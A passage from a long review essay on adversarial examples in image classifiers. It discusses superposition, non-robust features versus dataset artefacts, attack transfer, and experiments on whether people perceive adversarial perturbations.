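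That is a modest factor for one layer, but Gorton and Lewis (2025) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that the effect builds up, because features wrongly activated in one layer can be used to attack features in the next. Their account resembles the linear theory of Goodfellow and colleagues, in which many tiny changes add up to a large one. They add that the weights point in odd directions because unrelated features have to share space.

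### Evidence from small networks and real ones

Gorton and Lewis, of the interpretability company Goodfire, tested the idea on networks small enough to measure superposition directly. Each network compressed 100 input values into 20 hidden units and then reconstructed them. They controlled superposition by varying sparsity, the chance that an input value is zero. Rarer features interfere with each other less often, so the network tends to store more of them. They trained 30 networks at different levels of sparsity and attacked each one with input changes equal to 10% of the average length of an input. Because these networks do not assign labels, they measured an attack's success by how much it increased the reconstruction error.

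Networks with more superposition were generally more vulnerable, but vulnerability dipped at the point where the features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions. In that arrangement each feature overlaps with only one other, so an attacker has fewer overlaps to exploit.

Gorton and Lewis also ran the experiment in reverse. They trained the same kind of network on an equal mix of ordinary and attacked inputs, and it had less superposition. In one example they examined closely, the average overlap between features was about half that of the standard network.

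In ResNet-18 networks trained on ImageNet, the number of features sharing a layer had to be measured indirectly, using a sparse autoencoder. This is a small network trained to approximate a layer's activations as a combination of a few directions from a long list, and it should be less accurate when more features share the layer. It reconstructed the activations of adversarially trained networks more accurately than those of standard ones. Adversarial images also activated more of the autoencoder's directions. In the last group of layers, PGD examples activated an average of 351 directions, compared with 126 for ordinary images.

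But a one-step attack raised that count only to 128. An autoencoder may also need more directions to describe any activations unlike those it was trained on.

The larger problem is that the experiments on real networks don't establish the direction of cause and effect. Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that they could only change robustness and measure superposition there, not the reverse. The features account predicts the same outcome, because if adversarial training removes non-robust features, the network has fewer features to pack into the same space.

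*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* tested that prediction in the same kind of small network. Of the 100 input values, 30 were strong and 70, which stood in for non-robust features, were about thirty times weaker. Adversarial training made the network drop exactly the 70 weak inputs at all four levels of sparsity. Standard training dropped none at two of those levels.

The result is neat partly because of the experiment's design. With these settings the attacker's budget is about 1, while the weak values never exceed 0.2, so the attacker could overwrite any of them completely. The sparsity levels also came from a range in which adversarial training was already known to drop more features. Still, the experiment shows that the two accounts can describe the same event, one by which patterns the network uses and the other by how crowded its layers are.

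A similar objection applies to the experiments that varied sparsity. A network that stores more features gives an attacker more targets, and this alone might make it more vulnerable, however the features are arranged. Another concern is that the measure of superposition uses the size of the weights, and in many networks one can rescale the weights without changing any output. This does not matter for these small networks, because they use the same weights to store and read features, but it means the measure will not carry over to a ResNet.

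### Crowding and arrangement

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) give the best answer to the objection about extra targets in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, a revision of the 2025 paper *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition*. They built an artificial task where each input value is evidence for one class and the correct answer is the class with the most evidence. A linear network had to pass all the evidence through a layer with fewer dimensions than there were classes. Because the rule is known, they could recompute the correct answer after each attack and count only the cases where the network was wrong.

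The table gives accuracy under an attack with a budget of 0.2.

| Width of the layer | 1 class per dimension | 2 classes per dimension | 3 classes per dimension | 4 classes per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two dimensions | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| Five dimensions | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

Under attack, the network's accuracy was 11.1% with eight classes in two dimensions and 87.2% with ten classes in five dimensions. The second network was far more robust despite having more classes, so in this task crowding matters more than the number of features. When each class had its own dimension, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples, because any change that altered the network's answer also altered the correct answer.

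Stevinson and colleagues also derived the most efficient attack. To move an input from class j to class k, the attacker should change each input value in proportion to

(direction of that value) · (direction of class k − direction of class j).

The perturbations PGD found were close to this formula, with a cosine similarity of 0.97 for six classes in two dimensions and 0.92 for ninety classes in thirty. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because in a linear network the formula is the gradient of the difference between the two scores, and PGD follows gradients whether or not the directions overlap.

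The formula shows that the arrangement of the features matters as well as the crowding. With three arrows at 120 degrees, the reading of feature 1 minus the reading of feature 2 is 1.5 × (a₁ − a₂). Feature 3 interferes equally with both readings, so it has no effect on the choice between them. If arrows 1 and 2 are instead at right angles, with arrow 3 at 45 degrees to the first and 135 degrees to the second, the difference becomes a₁ − a₂ + 1.4a₃. Feature 3 is irrelevant to the choice, but each unit of it now changes the difference more than a unit of feature 1 or 2 does. Both arrangements store three features in two dimensions, but an attacker can use feature 3 to change the choice only in the second.

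To look for the same effect in image classifiers, Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers with a narrow layer just before the output. On CIFAR-10, they varied the layer's width from two dimensions to ten, one for each class. They tested whether the overlaps between class directions predicted how an attack would change the scores of classes it was not aimed at. For example, an attack that changed the classifier's prediction from "truck" to "car" also raised the score for "ship" and lowered the score for "horse". The correlation between the predicted and actual changes was 0.89 with two dimensions and 0.16 with ten. A ResNet-50 showed the same trend.

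Interference shapes attacks on real classifiers when the last layer is very narrow, but it is less clear that it causes much of their vulnerability. As the layer widened from two dimensions to ten, the average overlap between class directions fell from 0.61 to 0.12. Accuracy on ordinary images rose from 57.6% to 89.1%, but accuracy under attack at 2/255 rose only from 11.5% to 13.8%.

Stevinson and colleagues present these last figures as evidence that the vulnerability isn't just due to a lack of capacity, since accuracy on blurred or noisy images did improve with width. But the figures also fit poorly with the superposition account, because removing most of the overlap from the last layer hardly helped against attacks. Superposition in earlier layers could be responsible, or attacks could exploit some other weakness instead. Stevinson and colleagues claim that superposition is sufficient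 to create adversarial examples, but not that it is necessary.

Comparisons between network shapes are also hard to interpret. Huang and colleagues reported in 2022 that deep, narrow networks tend to be more robust than shallow, wide ones. This would be evidence against superposition as an explanation for adversarial examples if deep, narrow networks had more superposition overall, but it is not clear that they do. Superposition should be worse in narrow layers, yet two networks that learn the same features and have the same number of units may have the same amount in total.

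### Transfer and the shifted labels

The MIT thesis and superposition are mostly about different things, although the title of Gorton and Lewis's paper sets them against each other. Non-robust features are patterns in images, while superposition is a way for a network to store what it has learned.

In the worked example, the quantity a₁ − ½a₂ − ½a₃ is a function of the image, so it counts as a feature under the 2019 definition. It is useful because a₁ is useful, and it is more fragile than a₁ because an attacker can also act through a₂ and a₃. Superposition can therefore turn a robust pattern into a fragile feature. This feature resembles the mixture of robust signal and fragile noise that Goh considered a flaw in the definition, so superposition on its own belongs in World 1.

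This account is a more plausible version of World 1 than the earlier ones because it can explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks. Transfer was hard to explain before because separately trained networks should have different faults. Stevinson and colleagues found that whether they do depends on the data. When the input values in their artificial task were independent, networks with different starting weights arranged their features differently, and only 5% of adversarial examples transferred. When the values occurred together in pairs, transfer rose to 33%. When a pattern of correlations linked all the classes, the networks' arrangements were nearly the same, and transfer reached 98%.

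The vision transformers also arranged the classes of CIFAR-10 similarly across training runs. An exception was a transformer first trained on millions of other photographs. After further training on CIFAR-10, it was almost perfectly accurate, but the order of its classes varied at random between runs. If shared arrangements explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks, they should transfer less well between networks of this kind, which would be a useful test.

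Shared interference would also affect the figures from Crawford and colleagues. Under their score, a perturbation that exploited the interference would count as a change to a predictive feature, so the true share of adversarial examples due to faults could be higher than they report.

The shifted-label result is much harder to explain by superposition. Gorton and Lewis suggest that a new classifier can learn from adversarial perturbations because these contain "interfering combinations of genuinely useful circuits". They did not run a relabelling experiment, and the three-feature example suggests that their explanation is incomplete. In that example, an attack meant to raise the reading of feature 1 raises a₁ and lowers a₂ and a₃. The changes to a₂ and a₃ help the attack only because of how this network stores its features. Those features need not predict the target class in ordinary photographs,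 and if they don't, learning from them will not help a new classifier on the test set.

The change to a₁ carries useful information, but if a₁ is a robust pattern, a small perturbation can add only a trace of it. Goh measured this effect, which is called robust feature leakage. In the shifted-label set, the visible object would overwhelm such a trace. To get 43.7% of ordinary photographs right, the new classifier must use a pattern that predicts the class in natural images and is faint enough for the attack to reverse, which is a non-robust feature in the original sense. Superposition may help explain why a network reacts so strongly to the pattern, but not why the pattern predicts the class.

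Interference could carry information about classes. The vision transformers trained only on CIFAR-10 tended to place similar classes, such as cats and dogs, near each other. If features that overlap in the network also tend to occur together in photographs, the side effects of an attack might be weakly predictive too, which would make a shared fault harder to distinguish from a non-robust feature.

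If a perturbation fooled many separately trained networks, but training a new network on images containing it did not help that network classify ordinary photographs, this would be strong evidence that the fooled networks share faults. In the CIFAR-10 experiments described so far, perturbations that fooled other networks were also useful for training a new one to classify ordinary photographs.

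## Whether the patterns belong to the objects or only to the dataset

The shifted-label experiment shows that some fragile patterns help a network classify photographs it has never seen, but not where those patterns come from. The test photographs have the same source as the training photographs, so a faint texture that predicts "cat" could be the cat's fur or the noise of a camera used for most of the cats. Under the 2019 definition, both are useful non-robust features, because usefulness is an average over the data distribution, and that distribution includes the camera's noise.

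### Fur, cameras and training methods

A predictive pattern might be a fine detail of the object, like the texture of a dog's nose, or a regularity in how people took or selected the pictures, like camera noise. Either kind might help only networks that learn in a particular way, for example from labels.

Details of the objects should still predict the label when someone photographs the same kinds of object with other cameras in other places, but traces of the original cameras should not. A pattern that depends on the training method should stop helping the network predict the label when researchers train it another way on the same photographs. A pattern that is part of an object should reappear when someone recreates the object's recognisable form in a different image.

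The origin of a pattern matters even when nobody is attacking the network. In the earlier two-value example, a classifier that gave coordinate two slightly more weight than coordinate one was right on every unaltered image. Suppose coordinate two is camera noise, and a new batch of photographs comes from cameras used equally for both classes. The sign of coordinate two is then unrelated to the class, but it still determines every answer because it has the larger weight. Accuracy falls from 100% to 50%, while a classifier that used only coordinate one would still score 90%.

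The 2019 experiments include only a weak test of this kind. The classifier trained on the shifted-label set did as well on CIFAR-10.1 as on the original test set. But the makers of CIFAR-10.1 drew it from the same large collection of web images as CIFAR-10 and copied the original selection procedure, so it would contain most of the same traces of how people gathered the pictures.

### Small parts of recognisable things

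Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon argued in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) that many non-robust features respond to small parts of things people recognise. They distinguished three types of pattern:

- Type A patterns are recognisable, like the shape of a dog, and robust features respond to them.
- Type B patterns look meaningless on their own but are small components of a recognisable pattern, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers.
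- Type C patterns are artefacts of the dataset, unrelated to anything recognisable in the picture.

Non-robust features could respond to Type B patterns, Type C patterns or a mixture. The entanglement hypothesis is that standard networks learn many features that respond to Type B patterns, so their non-robust features are linked to their robust ones.

Part of a robust feature can be non-robust. Suppose a dog's outline covers 400 pixel values, each equal to 0.05y, and an L2 attacker has a budget of 0.5. Under Goh's formula, the sum of all 400 values has a robust usefulness of 1 − 0.5 × 20/20 = 0.5, so the outline is a robust feature. The sum of any four of the values has a robust usefulness of 1 − 0.5 × 2/0.2 = −4, so a piece that small is a non-robust feature, as is any piece covering fewer than 100 values.

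To test the hypothesis on real images, Springer and colleagues combined two of the procedures from 2019:

1. Train a classifier on the random-label or shifted-label set, so that it relies mainly on non-robust features.
2. Rebuild the test photographs from an adversarially trained network, as for the robustified set, so that only robust features should indicate the label.
3. Test the classifier on the rebuilt photographs.

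The classifier should do no better than guessing if its fragile features had nothing to do with the recognisable object. The table gives its accuracy in per cent. The last four columns differ in the size of the L2 change that the adversarially trained network had learned to resist.

| Training set | Ordinary photographs | Rebuilt, ε = 1/16 | Rebuilt, ε = 1/4 | Rebuilt, ε = 1/2 | Rebuilt, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
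| CIFAR-10, random-label | 46.8 | 23.3 | 22.1 | 23.4 | 21.4 |
| CIFAR-10, shifted-label | 21.9 | 11.1 | 12.8 | 14.3 | 13.2 |
| Restricted ImageNet, random-label | 49.2 | 24.3 | 24.6 | 28.6 | 31.4 |
| Restricted ImageNet, shifted-label | 38.3 | 23.2 | 21.8 | 24.4 | 23.7 |

Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10 and about 11% on Restricted ImageNet, which Springer and colleagues shrank to 64 pixels by 64.

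The random-label rows are weak evidence, because Goh got 23.5% accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs from robust feature leakage alone. The shifted-label rows are better evidence, because a classifier that used only the robust features of the rebuilt photographs would predict the shifted labels and score well below chance. A score of 11% to 14% therefore suggests that some of the classifier's fragile features respond to the rebuilt dog and favour the correct label. Springer and colleagues treat these figures as a lower bound on what Type B patterns can explain.

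The margins on CIFAR-10 are small, though. With 10,000 test images, sampling error is about 0.3 percentage points, but the results do not include variation between training runs, which could be much larger. The classifier had also learned unusually little from the shifted labels. It classified 21.9% of ordinary photographs correctly, compared with 43.7% in 2019 and 33.4% when Crawford and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2026. The margins on Restricted ImageNet look more convincing, but dogs may be so common there that a classifier that ignored the image and answered "dog" 40% of the time would score about 26%.

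The rebuilt photographs may also contain Type C patterns, because the rebuilding procedure could add faint patterns that are typical of the class but unrelated to the object's form. The risk should be greatest at ε = 1/16, where the source network resists changes only an eighth as large as those in the relabelled sets. But on CIFAR-10 the shifted-label classifier did slightly better at ε = 1/2 and ε = 1 than at ε = 1/16, which is some evidence against this explanation.

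Springer and colleagues also used entanglement to predict which attacks would transfer better. Many different small parts could identify the same dog, so separately trained networks might rely on different parts but should agree more on the whole animal. An attack on a slightly robust network has to alter larger patterns, so it should transfer better than an attack on a standard one. Their results on CIFAR-10, with an L2 budget of 2, matched this prediction. Attacks made on a standard ResNet-50 seldom led networks of other designs to choose the attacker's target class, while attacks made on a ResNet-50 trained at ε of about 1/16 succeeded far more often. The advantage shrank when the source network was more robust than that.

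They also reported that a standard classifier correctly labelled 83.7% of the photographs rebuilt from a barely robust network (ε = 1/32), but only 58.3% of those rebuilt from another standard network. They took this to mean that networks share robust features more than non-robust ones. A simpler reading is that photographs rebuilt from a standard network still look like the pictures they started from, so the visible object misleads the classifier.

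They conclude only that at least some non-robust features indicate the same things in a photograph that robust features do. This is consistent with there being any number of Type C patterns.

### Regularities that fail on other photographs

In another of the 2019 Distill comments, Justin Gilmer and Dan Hendrycks accepted that models rely on such patterns but saw nothing special about adversarial examples. They wrote that researchers who study distribution shift already agreed that models fail on new data largely because they rely on superficial statistics. These are correlations that hold in the training images and in test images from the same source, and that people may not use or notice. On this view, an adversarial example is just the worst case of distribution shift, in which an attacker chooses the new data.

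In the best illustration of these patterns, which involves no attacker, researchers passed ImageNet photographs through an extreme high-pass filter, which removes everything except the finest detail, and then trained and tested models on the results. The filtered images look completely grey to people, but the models reached 50% top-1 accuracy, meaning that their first choice among a thousand classes was correct for half of the test images. Haohan Wang and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University found that networks did worse on images without their high-frequency information, according to Communications of the ACM.

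The high-pass result is good evidence that photographs contain a great deal of predictive information that people overlook, but weaker evidence that this information is superficial. The finest detail in a photograph of a dog includes both the edges of its hairs and camera noise, and either could account for the 50% accuracy because the training and test images came from the same dataset. The patterns in the grey images also become visible to people when the contrast is increased. The experiment doesn't measure robustness, although a small perturbation should be able to reverse low-contrast patterns like these.

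Gilmer and Hendrycks concluded that researchers should test models on many kinds of changed data instead of concentrating on tiny perturbations, partly because adversarial training can make a model worse at coping with other changes, such as fog. The MIT group agreed that models should withstand a much broader set of changes, but replied that most researchers had seen sensitivity to noise as a fault that better models would not have, rather than as a result of learning useful features. They added that any other family of predictive patterns that people can't make sense of would only strengthen their thesis.

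That reply is a fair defence of the thesis, since a camera's noise is as much a part of the data as a cat's fur. But it does not help anyone who wants to know whether a classifier will work on photographs from other sources.

### Patterns that help only one way of training

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li and colleagues kept the images fixed and changed how networks learned from them. They were motivated by a comparison with backdoors, which are meaningless marks that someone plants in training images so that a network will associate them with a label. A backdoor mark predicts the label perfectly but has nothing to do with the object. Li and colleagues therefore argued that a pattern should not count as a real feature just because it helps a network that learns from labels.

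They treated a feature g as a filter that turns one image into another, for example by keeping only its edges. For each way of training T, they trained a network on the filtered images and then fitted a linear classifier to its output. The relative usefulness of the feature is

(accuracy after training on the filtered images) / (accuracy after training on complete images),

and its cross-paradigm usefulness is the lowest value of this ratio over all the ways of training. Dividing by the accuracy on complete images prevents a training method that does badly on everything from deciding the outcome.

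Li and colleagues trained models with labels and also with three self-supervised methods, which learn from the images alone: SimCLR, a form of contrastive learning; a masked autoencoder, which fills in hidden patches; and DDPM, a diffusion model. The table compares the two kinds of image.

| Measure | Robust features | Non-robust features |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, training with labels only | 0.854 | 0.823 |
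| CIFAR-10, worst of four methods | 0.791 | 0.307 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, worst of four methods | 0.672 | 0.134 |

Robust and non-robust features appear almost equally useful when models are trained with labels. But non-robust features are much less useful when assessed across all four training methods, and Li and colleagues concluded that they are shortcuts tied to one way of training, not real features.

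The comparison is uneven because, for these experiments, Li and colleagues made each non-robust image by changing an unrelated photograph by an L2 distance of at most 0.5, but let the robust images change without limit. A non-robust image labelled "dog" may therefore still clearly show a ship. Training on labels rewards a network for using the faint pattern rather than the ship, because only the pattern predicts the label. A masked autoencoder is instead trained to reconstruct the picture, and ignoring a perturbation of length 0.5 adds at most 0.25 to the squared error summed over all 3,072 values. It will therefore learn to represent ships, and the linear classifier fitted afterwards can use only what the network has represented.

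So the low scores may mean that the patterns are faint compared with the rest of the image, not that they are uninformative. The images that Li and colleagues built from noise don't contain the misleading ship, and the results from them are more mixed. A new masked autoencoder that learned from images made with a masked autoencoder reached 22.2% accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs. A contrastive network reached 21.7%, so it could evidently use almost as much of what the images contained. Networks that learned from the same images with labels reached only 12.0%, hardly better than guessing. Several self-supervised methods may therefore use some of the same fragile patterns, even if not all training methods do.

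Whether failure under another training method shows that a feature is not real depends on what "real" means. If it means that any good learner would pick up the feature, then Li and colleagues have fairly strong evidence that many non-robust features don't qualify. But their score is a minimum across training methods, so adding a fifth method can never raise it and may lower it. A feature can therefore lose its status because someone invents a learner that does not use it. A pattern that classifies new photographs correctly still carries information about them, regardless of which networks can use it. A backdoor mark does not meet this second standard, since it would be absent from ordinary photographs.

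In a 2026 preprint, *Adversarial Vulnerability Transcends Computational Paradigms*, Hsain, Abdelkader and colleagues perturbed CIFAR-10 images to fool a neural network called VGG16. They then gave the images to simpler classifiers whose only input was a hand-designed summary of each image, a histogram of its edge directions. Accuracy fell in every case. With one setting of the histogram and an L-infinity budget of 4/255, a one-step attack reduced a kernel support vector machine's accuracy from 74.3% to 31.0%. If this result holds up, the perturbations change something that even a hand-designed summary captures.

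Most of that drop probably comes from memorisation, because Hsain and colleagues scored the classifiers on the same images they had trained on, which greatly inflated the clean accuracy. On images held out of training, the kernel machine had scored only 33.4%, close to its accuracy under attack. But a linear classifier that had memorised little, scoring 41.3% on held-out images and 42.0% on its training images, still fell to 27.4% under attack. Hsain and colleagues did not compare the attack with random noise of the same size, which also disturbs edges. PGD is the stronger attack on VGG16, yet it did less damage than the one-step attack to every classifier in every setting. One might expect this if the damage came from general corruption of the edges rather than from the particular features that VGG16 uses.

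Li and colleagues also tested robust features. They rebuilt CIFAR-10 from a network trained to resist L-infinity attacks, then trained new networks on the rebuilt images without any attacks. Accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255 was 3.5% for training with labels, 2.7% for the masked autoencoder and 0.2% for contrastive learning. The robust features were useful under every method, but no method produced a network with real robustness. Li and colleagues inferred that images alone cannot make a network robust, and that some of the vulnerability must come from the model.

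Crawford and colleagues dispute that reading. A network trained on their own robustified set kept 42.2% accuracy under a PGD attack of 3/255, compared with 3.7% for standard training on the original photographs, so the images do convey some robustness. To find out why the images don't convey more, Crawford and colleagues repeated the rebuilding using the network trained on the robustified images. If that network had learned only robust features, the new images should have looked like the photographs whose activations they matched. Instead they looked like the photographs from which the rebuilding started, as images rebuilt from a standard network do.

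This is a judgement by eye, but it agrees with the entanglement hypothesis, since an image that contains a robust pattern also contains its small fragile parts. Crawford and colleagues conclude that the features depend on how a network processes the image as well as on the dataset. If that is right, whether a pattern belongs to the object is a separate question from whether a network's use of it is robust. The nose, for example, is part of the dog even when an attacker can reverse a network's response to it.

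### Artefacts that still inform

The philosopher Cameron Buckner offered a different way to think about such patterns in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2020. The debate had settled into two camps, he wrote, one treating non-robust features as accumulated noise and the other as real patterns in the data. He thought that some of them might be artefacts, by which he meant systematic and reproducible patterns that arise from an interaction between an instrument and the world. (This is broader than a Type C pattern, since the instrument can be the network itself.)

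The Doppler effect is one of his examples. The horn of a passing train seems to drop in pitch, and a naive listener may conclude that the horn has changed. Someone who understands the effect can use the shift to work out how fast the source is moving, as weather forecasters do. The shift was always informative, but people were liable to draw the wrong conclusion from it until they knew its cause.

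Another of his examples is closer to machine learning. A Fourier series approximates a signal by adding up smooth waves. Where the signal jumps, the sum overshoots, and adding more waves squeezes the overshoot closer to the jump without removing it. The overshoot reliably indicates where the jump is but gives a false value for the signal's height. It may help an engineer pick out the phases of a heartbeat, but it could cause a serious mistake if the engineer is measuring voltage to calibrate a pacemaker.

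This makes "artefact" hard to define, as Buckner admits. If an artefact is an unwanted error, the same overshoot is an artefact for one engineer and a signal for the other. He also warns against dismissing every inscrutable pattern. Many birds have four types of colour receptor and see real contrasts in plumage that most people cannot. The example is also an answer to Li and colleagues, because a training method may miss a pattern that is really there, just as most people miss those contrasts.

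This question is related to an old problem about induction. Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" for things that are green before some date or blue after it, and asked why scientists should generalise about green emeralds and not grue ones, when the evidence so far fits both. W. V. Quine answered that evolution had shaped people to notice properties that were worth tracking. That answer does not support relying on non-robust features, since people do not notice them. But Quine also expected mature sciences to stop relying on the human sense of similarity and keep whatever properties led to successful predictions, so on his view a pattern's strangeness would not be a reason to reject it.

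Buckner proposed classifying non-robust features, finding out which network designs and settings produce each kind, and triangulating. He takes triangulation from sociology, where no single survey method is fully trustworthy, so researchers give more credence to an answer that several independent methods produce. Here, it means training many different kinds of network on the same data and trusting the features that keep appearing. Li and colleagues' experiments three years later come close to this. Crawford and colleagues' comparison of retrained copies is much narrower, because the copies all have the same design.

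Triangulation works better as a reason to trust a pattern than as a reason to reject one, and Buckner notes that it is hard to choose which settings to vary without already knowing which ones matter. His example of success is the faint checkerboard that used to appear in computer-generated photographs. Researchers traced it to the way one step of the network spaced out its calculations, and could then predict it and largely remove it. Nobody has traced a non-robust feature to its cause like this in the CIFAR-10 experiments described here. Until someone does, it is hard to know where such a feature can be relied on. An archive could safely use the noise of its own camera to sort its own pictures, but the same classifier would be useless for anyone else's.

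## What people can perceive in the perturbations

Wherever non-robust features come from, Ilyas and colleagues were confident that people cannot make sense of them. They described the features as imperceptible, and as brittle and therefore incomprehensible to humans. Their evidence came from classifiers, though, not from tests on people, and the two adjectives could mean any of four things:

- People cannot detect that the image has changed.
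- People cannot name what changed.
- The change does not influence people's judgement.
- People would not accept the pattern as evidence for the label.

These claims are easy to confuse, but each can be true when the next is false. If someone makes a photograph of a dog slightly bluer to push a classifier towards "plane", a viewer who never saw the original can't tell that it has changed, but could name the blue when asked what might suggest a plane. If a retoucher slightly enlarges the pupils in a portrait, a viewer may find the face friendlier without being able to say what is different. And someone who glances at a photograph of a husky may overlook its collar and call the animal a wolf. The collar didn't influence that answer, but the viewer would accept it as evidence for "dog" once somebody pointed it out.

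A recognisable feature is one that people can perceive and would also accept as evidence. An experiment can therefore show that people notice a perturbation, or that it sways them, without showing that it is recognisable.

The size of the change matters too. Most of the experiments on people limit the change to any single pixel value, measured in steps on a 255-step brightness scale. This kind of limit is called an L-infinity budget, and eight steps is a common choice. Ilyas and colleagues used L2 budgets, which come to about two steps per value when spread evenly over an image.

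### Noticing a small change

Researchers often call a perturbation imperceptible without testing whether people can see it. In 2025, *Enhancing Adversarial Defense via Brain Activity Integration Without Adversarial Examples* called changes of two steps imperceptible because they passed the thresholds on two numerical measures of image quality. The thresholds came from an earlier study rather than a new test of observers.

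*Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) tested whether people could detect perturbations designed to fool models that process both images and language. Participants saw 25 perturbed and 25 clean images in random order and labelled each one "perturbed" or "clean". They flagged 42% of the perturbed images when the budget was 16 steps and 27.4% when it was eight. These rates are evidence of detection only if participants flagged clean images less often, since someone who flagged 27.4% of all the images at random would get the same eight-step score.

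In a second test, ten people each saw 40 images, ten from each of four attacks, and picked the 20 that looked most perturbed. They were told that half the images were perturbed, but all of them were, with the same budget of 16 steps. Picking at random would have selected, on average, half the images from each attack. Participants picked 84% of the images from one attack and only about 30% of those from two others, so the visibility of a perturbation depends heavily on its pattern as well as its budget.

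### Small changes that sway a choice

A change that a viewer would dismiss as noise can still affect what the viewer chooses. The best evidence comes from Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*. They showed people two altered copies of the same photograph, so that the visible object could not favour either copy. For example, participants might see two pictures of an omelette, one perturbed towards "cat" and the other towards "truck", and choose the more catlike one with no time limit. The perturbations came from attacks on several networks at once and changed each pixel value by at most 2, 4, 8 or 16 steps.

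There were three versions of the experiment, each with just under 400 people:

1. Both copies showed the class in question, such as a cat. One perturbation made networks more confident that it was a cat, and the other made them less confident.
2. The photograph showed something else. One copy had a perturbation towards "cat", and the other had the same perturbation flipped left to right.
3. The photograph showed something else, and the two perturbations aimed at different classes.

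In all three versions, more than half of people's choices were the copy that the networks favoured. The 95% confidence interval for the advantage over guessing was 3 to 5 percentage points in the first version and 5 to 7 in each of the other two.

The first version is weak because a perturbation could make a cat more catlike just by sharpening the picture. In the second, people might have picked whichever copy looked more distorted, although a separate control experiment suggested that they did not. The third version avoids both problems, because people's choices between the same two pictures changed when the question changed from "Which is more catlike?" to "Which is more like a truck?", and a preference for sharp or distorted pictures cannot explain that. But the question is strange to ask about an omelette, and people may have interpreted it differently.

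The effect on people is small. In the third version, with changes of two steps, people's choices followed the perturbation 52% of the time, compared with 85.3% for a network that was not used to make the perturbations. If the perturbation determined some choices and the rest were 50/50 guesses, it determined about 4% of people's choices and 71% of the network's. People also made few mistakes when classifying a single perturbed image, even with changes of 16 steps.

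This experiment does not show that people use non-robust features. PGD also leaves faint traces of robust features in an image, which Goh measured in the random-label set. When people compare two copies of the same photograph, the visible object is the same in both, so a faint trace of fur or whiskers could decide their choice. Attacking several networks at once may strengthen such traces, because it favours patterns that the networks share. The entanglement hypothesis, which holds that many non-robust features respond to small parts of recognisable things, would also predict a weak influence on people.

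Another result from the same study fits either explanation. Veerabadran and colleagues asked 396 people to choose between perturbations from two networks, one convolutional and one based on self-attention, the mechanism in vision transformers. People preferred the self-attention network's perturbations, which had more edges. The difference in edges predicted their choices only weakly, with a correlation of 0.16, but people do use edges to see shapes. Since perturbations from both kinds of network influenced people, the researchers attribute the overlap between human and network responses to subtle statistics of natural images, not to similarity between a network's design and the brain's.

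### Larger changes to photographs

Testing people on adversarial images in this way goes back to *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018). The study used perturbations of 32 steps, which are visible on a screen. Each of 38 participants saw an image for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by a rapid series of random patterns, and then chose between two classes such as cat and dog. The perturbations came from an attack on ten networks, each with an added layer that imitated how human sight blurs away from the centre of gaze.

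As a control, Elsayed and colleagues turned the perturbation upside down before adding it to the image. This kept its size and texture but broke its alignment with the photograph. The flipped perturbation changed the answers of two test networks on fewer than 1.5% of images. People made more errors with the aligned perturbation than with the flipped one. Veerabadran and colleagues put the difference at 4 to 9 percentage points, but their first experiment appears to use the same data, so their paper is probably not an independent replication.

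A perturbation could cause errors just by hiding useful parts of the picture. To test this, Elsayed and colleagues also ran trials in which neither of the answers offered was right. For example, they might perturb an image of an aeroplane towards "dog", now using 40 steps, and ask whether it showed a cat or a dog. For all three pairs of classes, people chose the class the image had been perturbed towards significantly more than half the time, so the perturbations did more than hide parts of the picture.

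Elsayed and colleagues reported that people with no time limit were generally not fooled. In a later test by Veerabadran and colleagues, about 50 people classified images of cats and dogs without a time limit, and got 13.5% wrong with the aligned perturbation and 8.9% with the flipped one. This makes the earlier finding a little less clear, though Veerabadran and colleagues accepted that perturbations this large may partly work by obscuring the image.

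Perturbations from an adversarially trained network can have much stronger effects. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, recruited 119 people to sort images into the nine classes of Restricted ImageNet after seeing each for 200 milliseconds. They concentrated on L2 budgets of up to 30, ten times what Ilyas and colleagues allowed on the same dataset. A perturbation of size 30, spread evenly over the image, changes each colour value by about 20 steps. The typical distance between two ImageNet photographs is much larger, about 130.

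About 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original class when the perturbation had a budget of 30 and came from a network trained to resist changes of up to 3. When the attack targeted a particular class, people chose that class 60% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. Perturbations of the same size from a standard ResNet-50 had almost no effect. Results were similar for exposure times between 100 and 800 milliseconds, so the brief viewing does not explain the difference.

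These images may not count as adversarial examples for people, because it isn't clear that the viewers are making a mistake. If most viewers see a dog in an altered photograph of a frog, perhaps it has become a picture of a dog. Elsayed and colleagues had already pointed out that the true class is hard to define once an image no longer records a real scene. They avoided the problem by assuming that their perturbations were too small to change the class, but that assumption is much harder to justify for the images that Gaziv and colleagues made.

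The result also undermines the link that Ilyas and colleagues drew between brittleness and incomprehensibility. With a budget of 30, an attacker can apparently reverse patterns that people use to tell a dog from a frog. Those patterns are therefore non-robust at that budget by the 2019 definition, even though people recognise them easily.

The standard network's perturbations had little effect on people, even at ten times the usual size limit, which is good evidence for the 2019 claim that people do not recognise non-robust features. However, the test was less sensitive than asking people to choose between two copies of one photograph, and the attack used one network instead of several. This may be why the test missed the small effect that Veerabadran and colleagues found.

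*Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (2025) found a similar contrast between robust and standard networks when it used both to model brain areas that respond to faces, bodies and scenes. A pilot test suggested that most of its perturbations were too small for people to notice. But its findings concern models fitted to existing brain scans, not what people perceive.

An adversarially trained network can still categorise images very differently from people. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) compared four robust networks with 60 people, and each network matched their judgements between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time. The people were much more consistent with each other, and a model that captured their shared judgements should have scored at least 85%.

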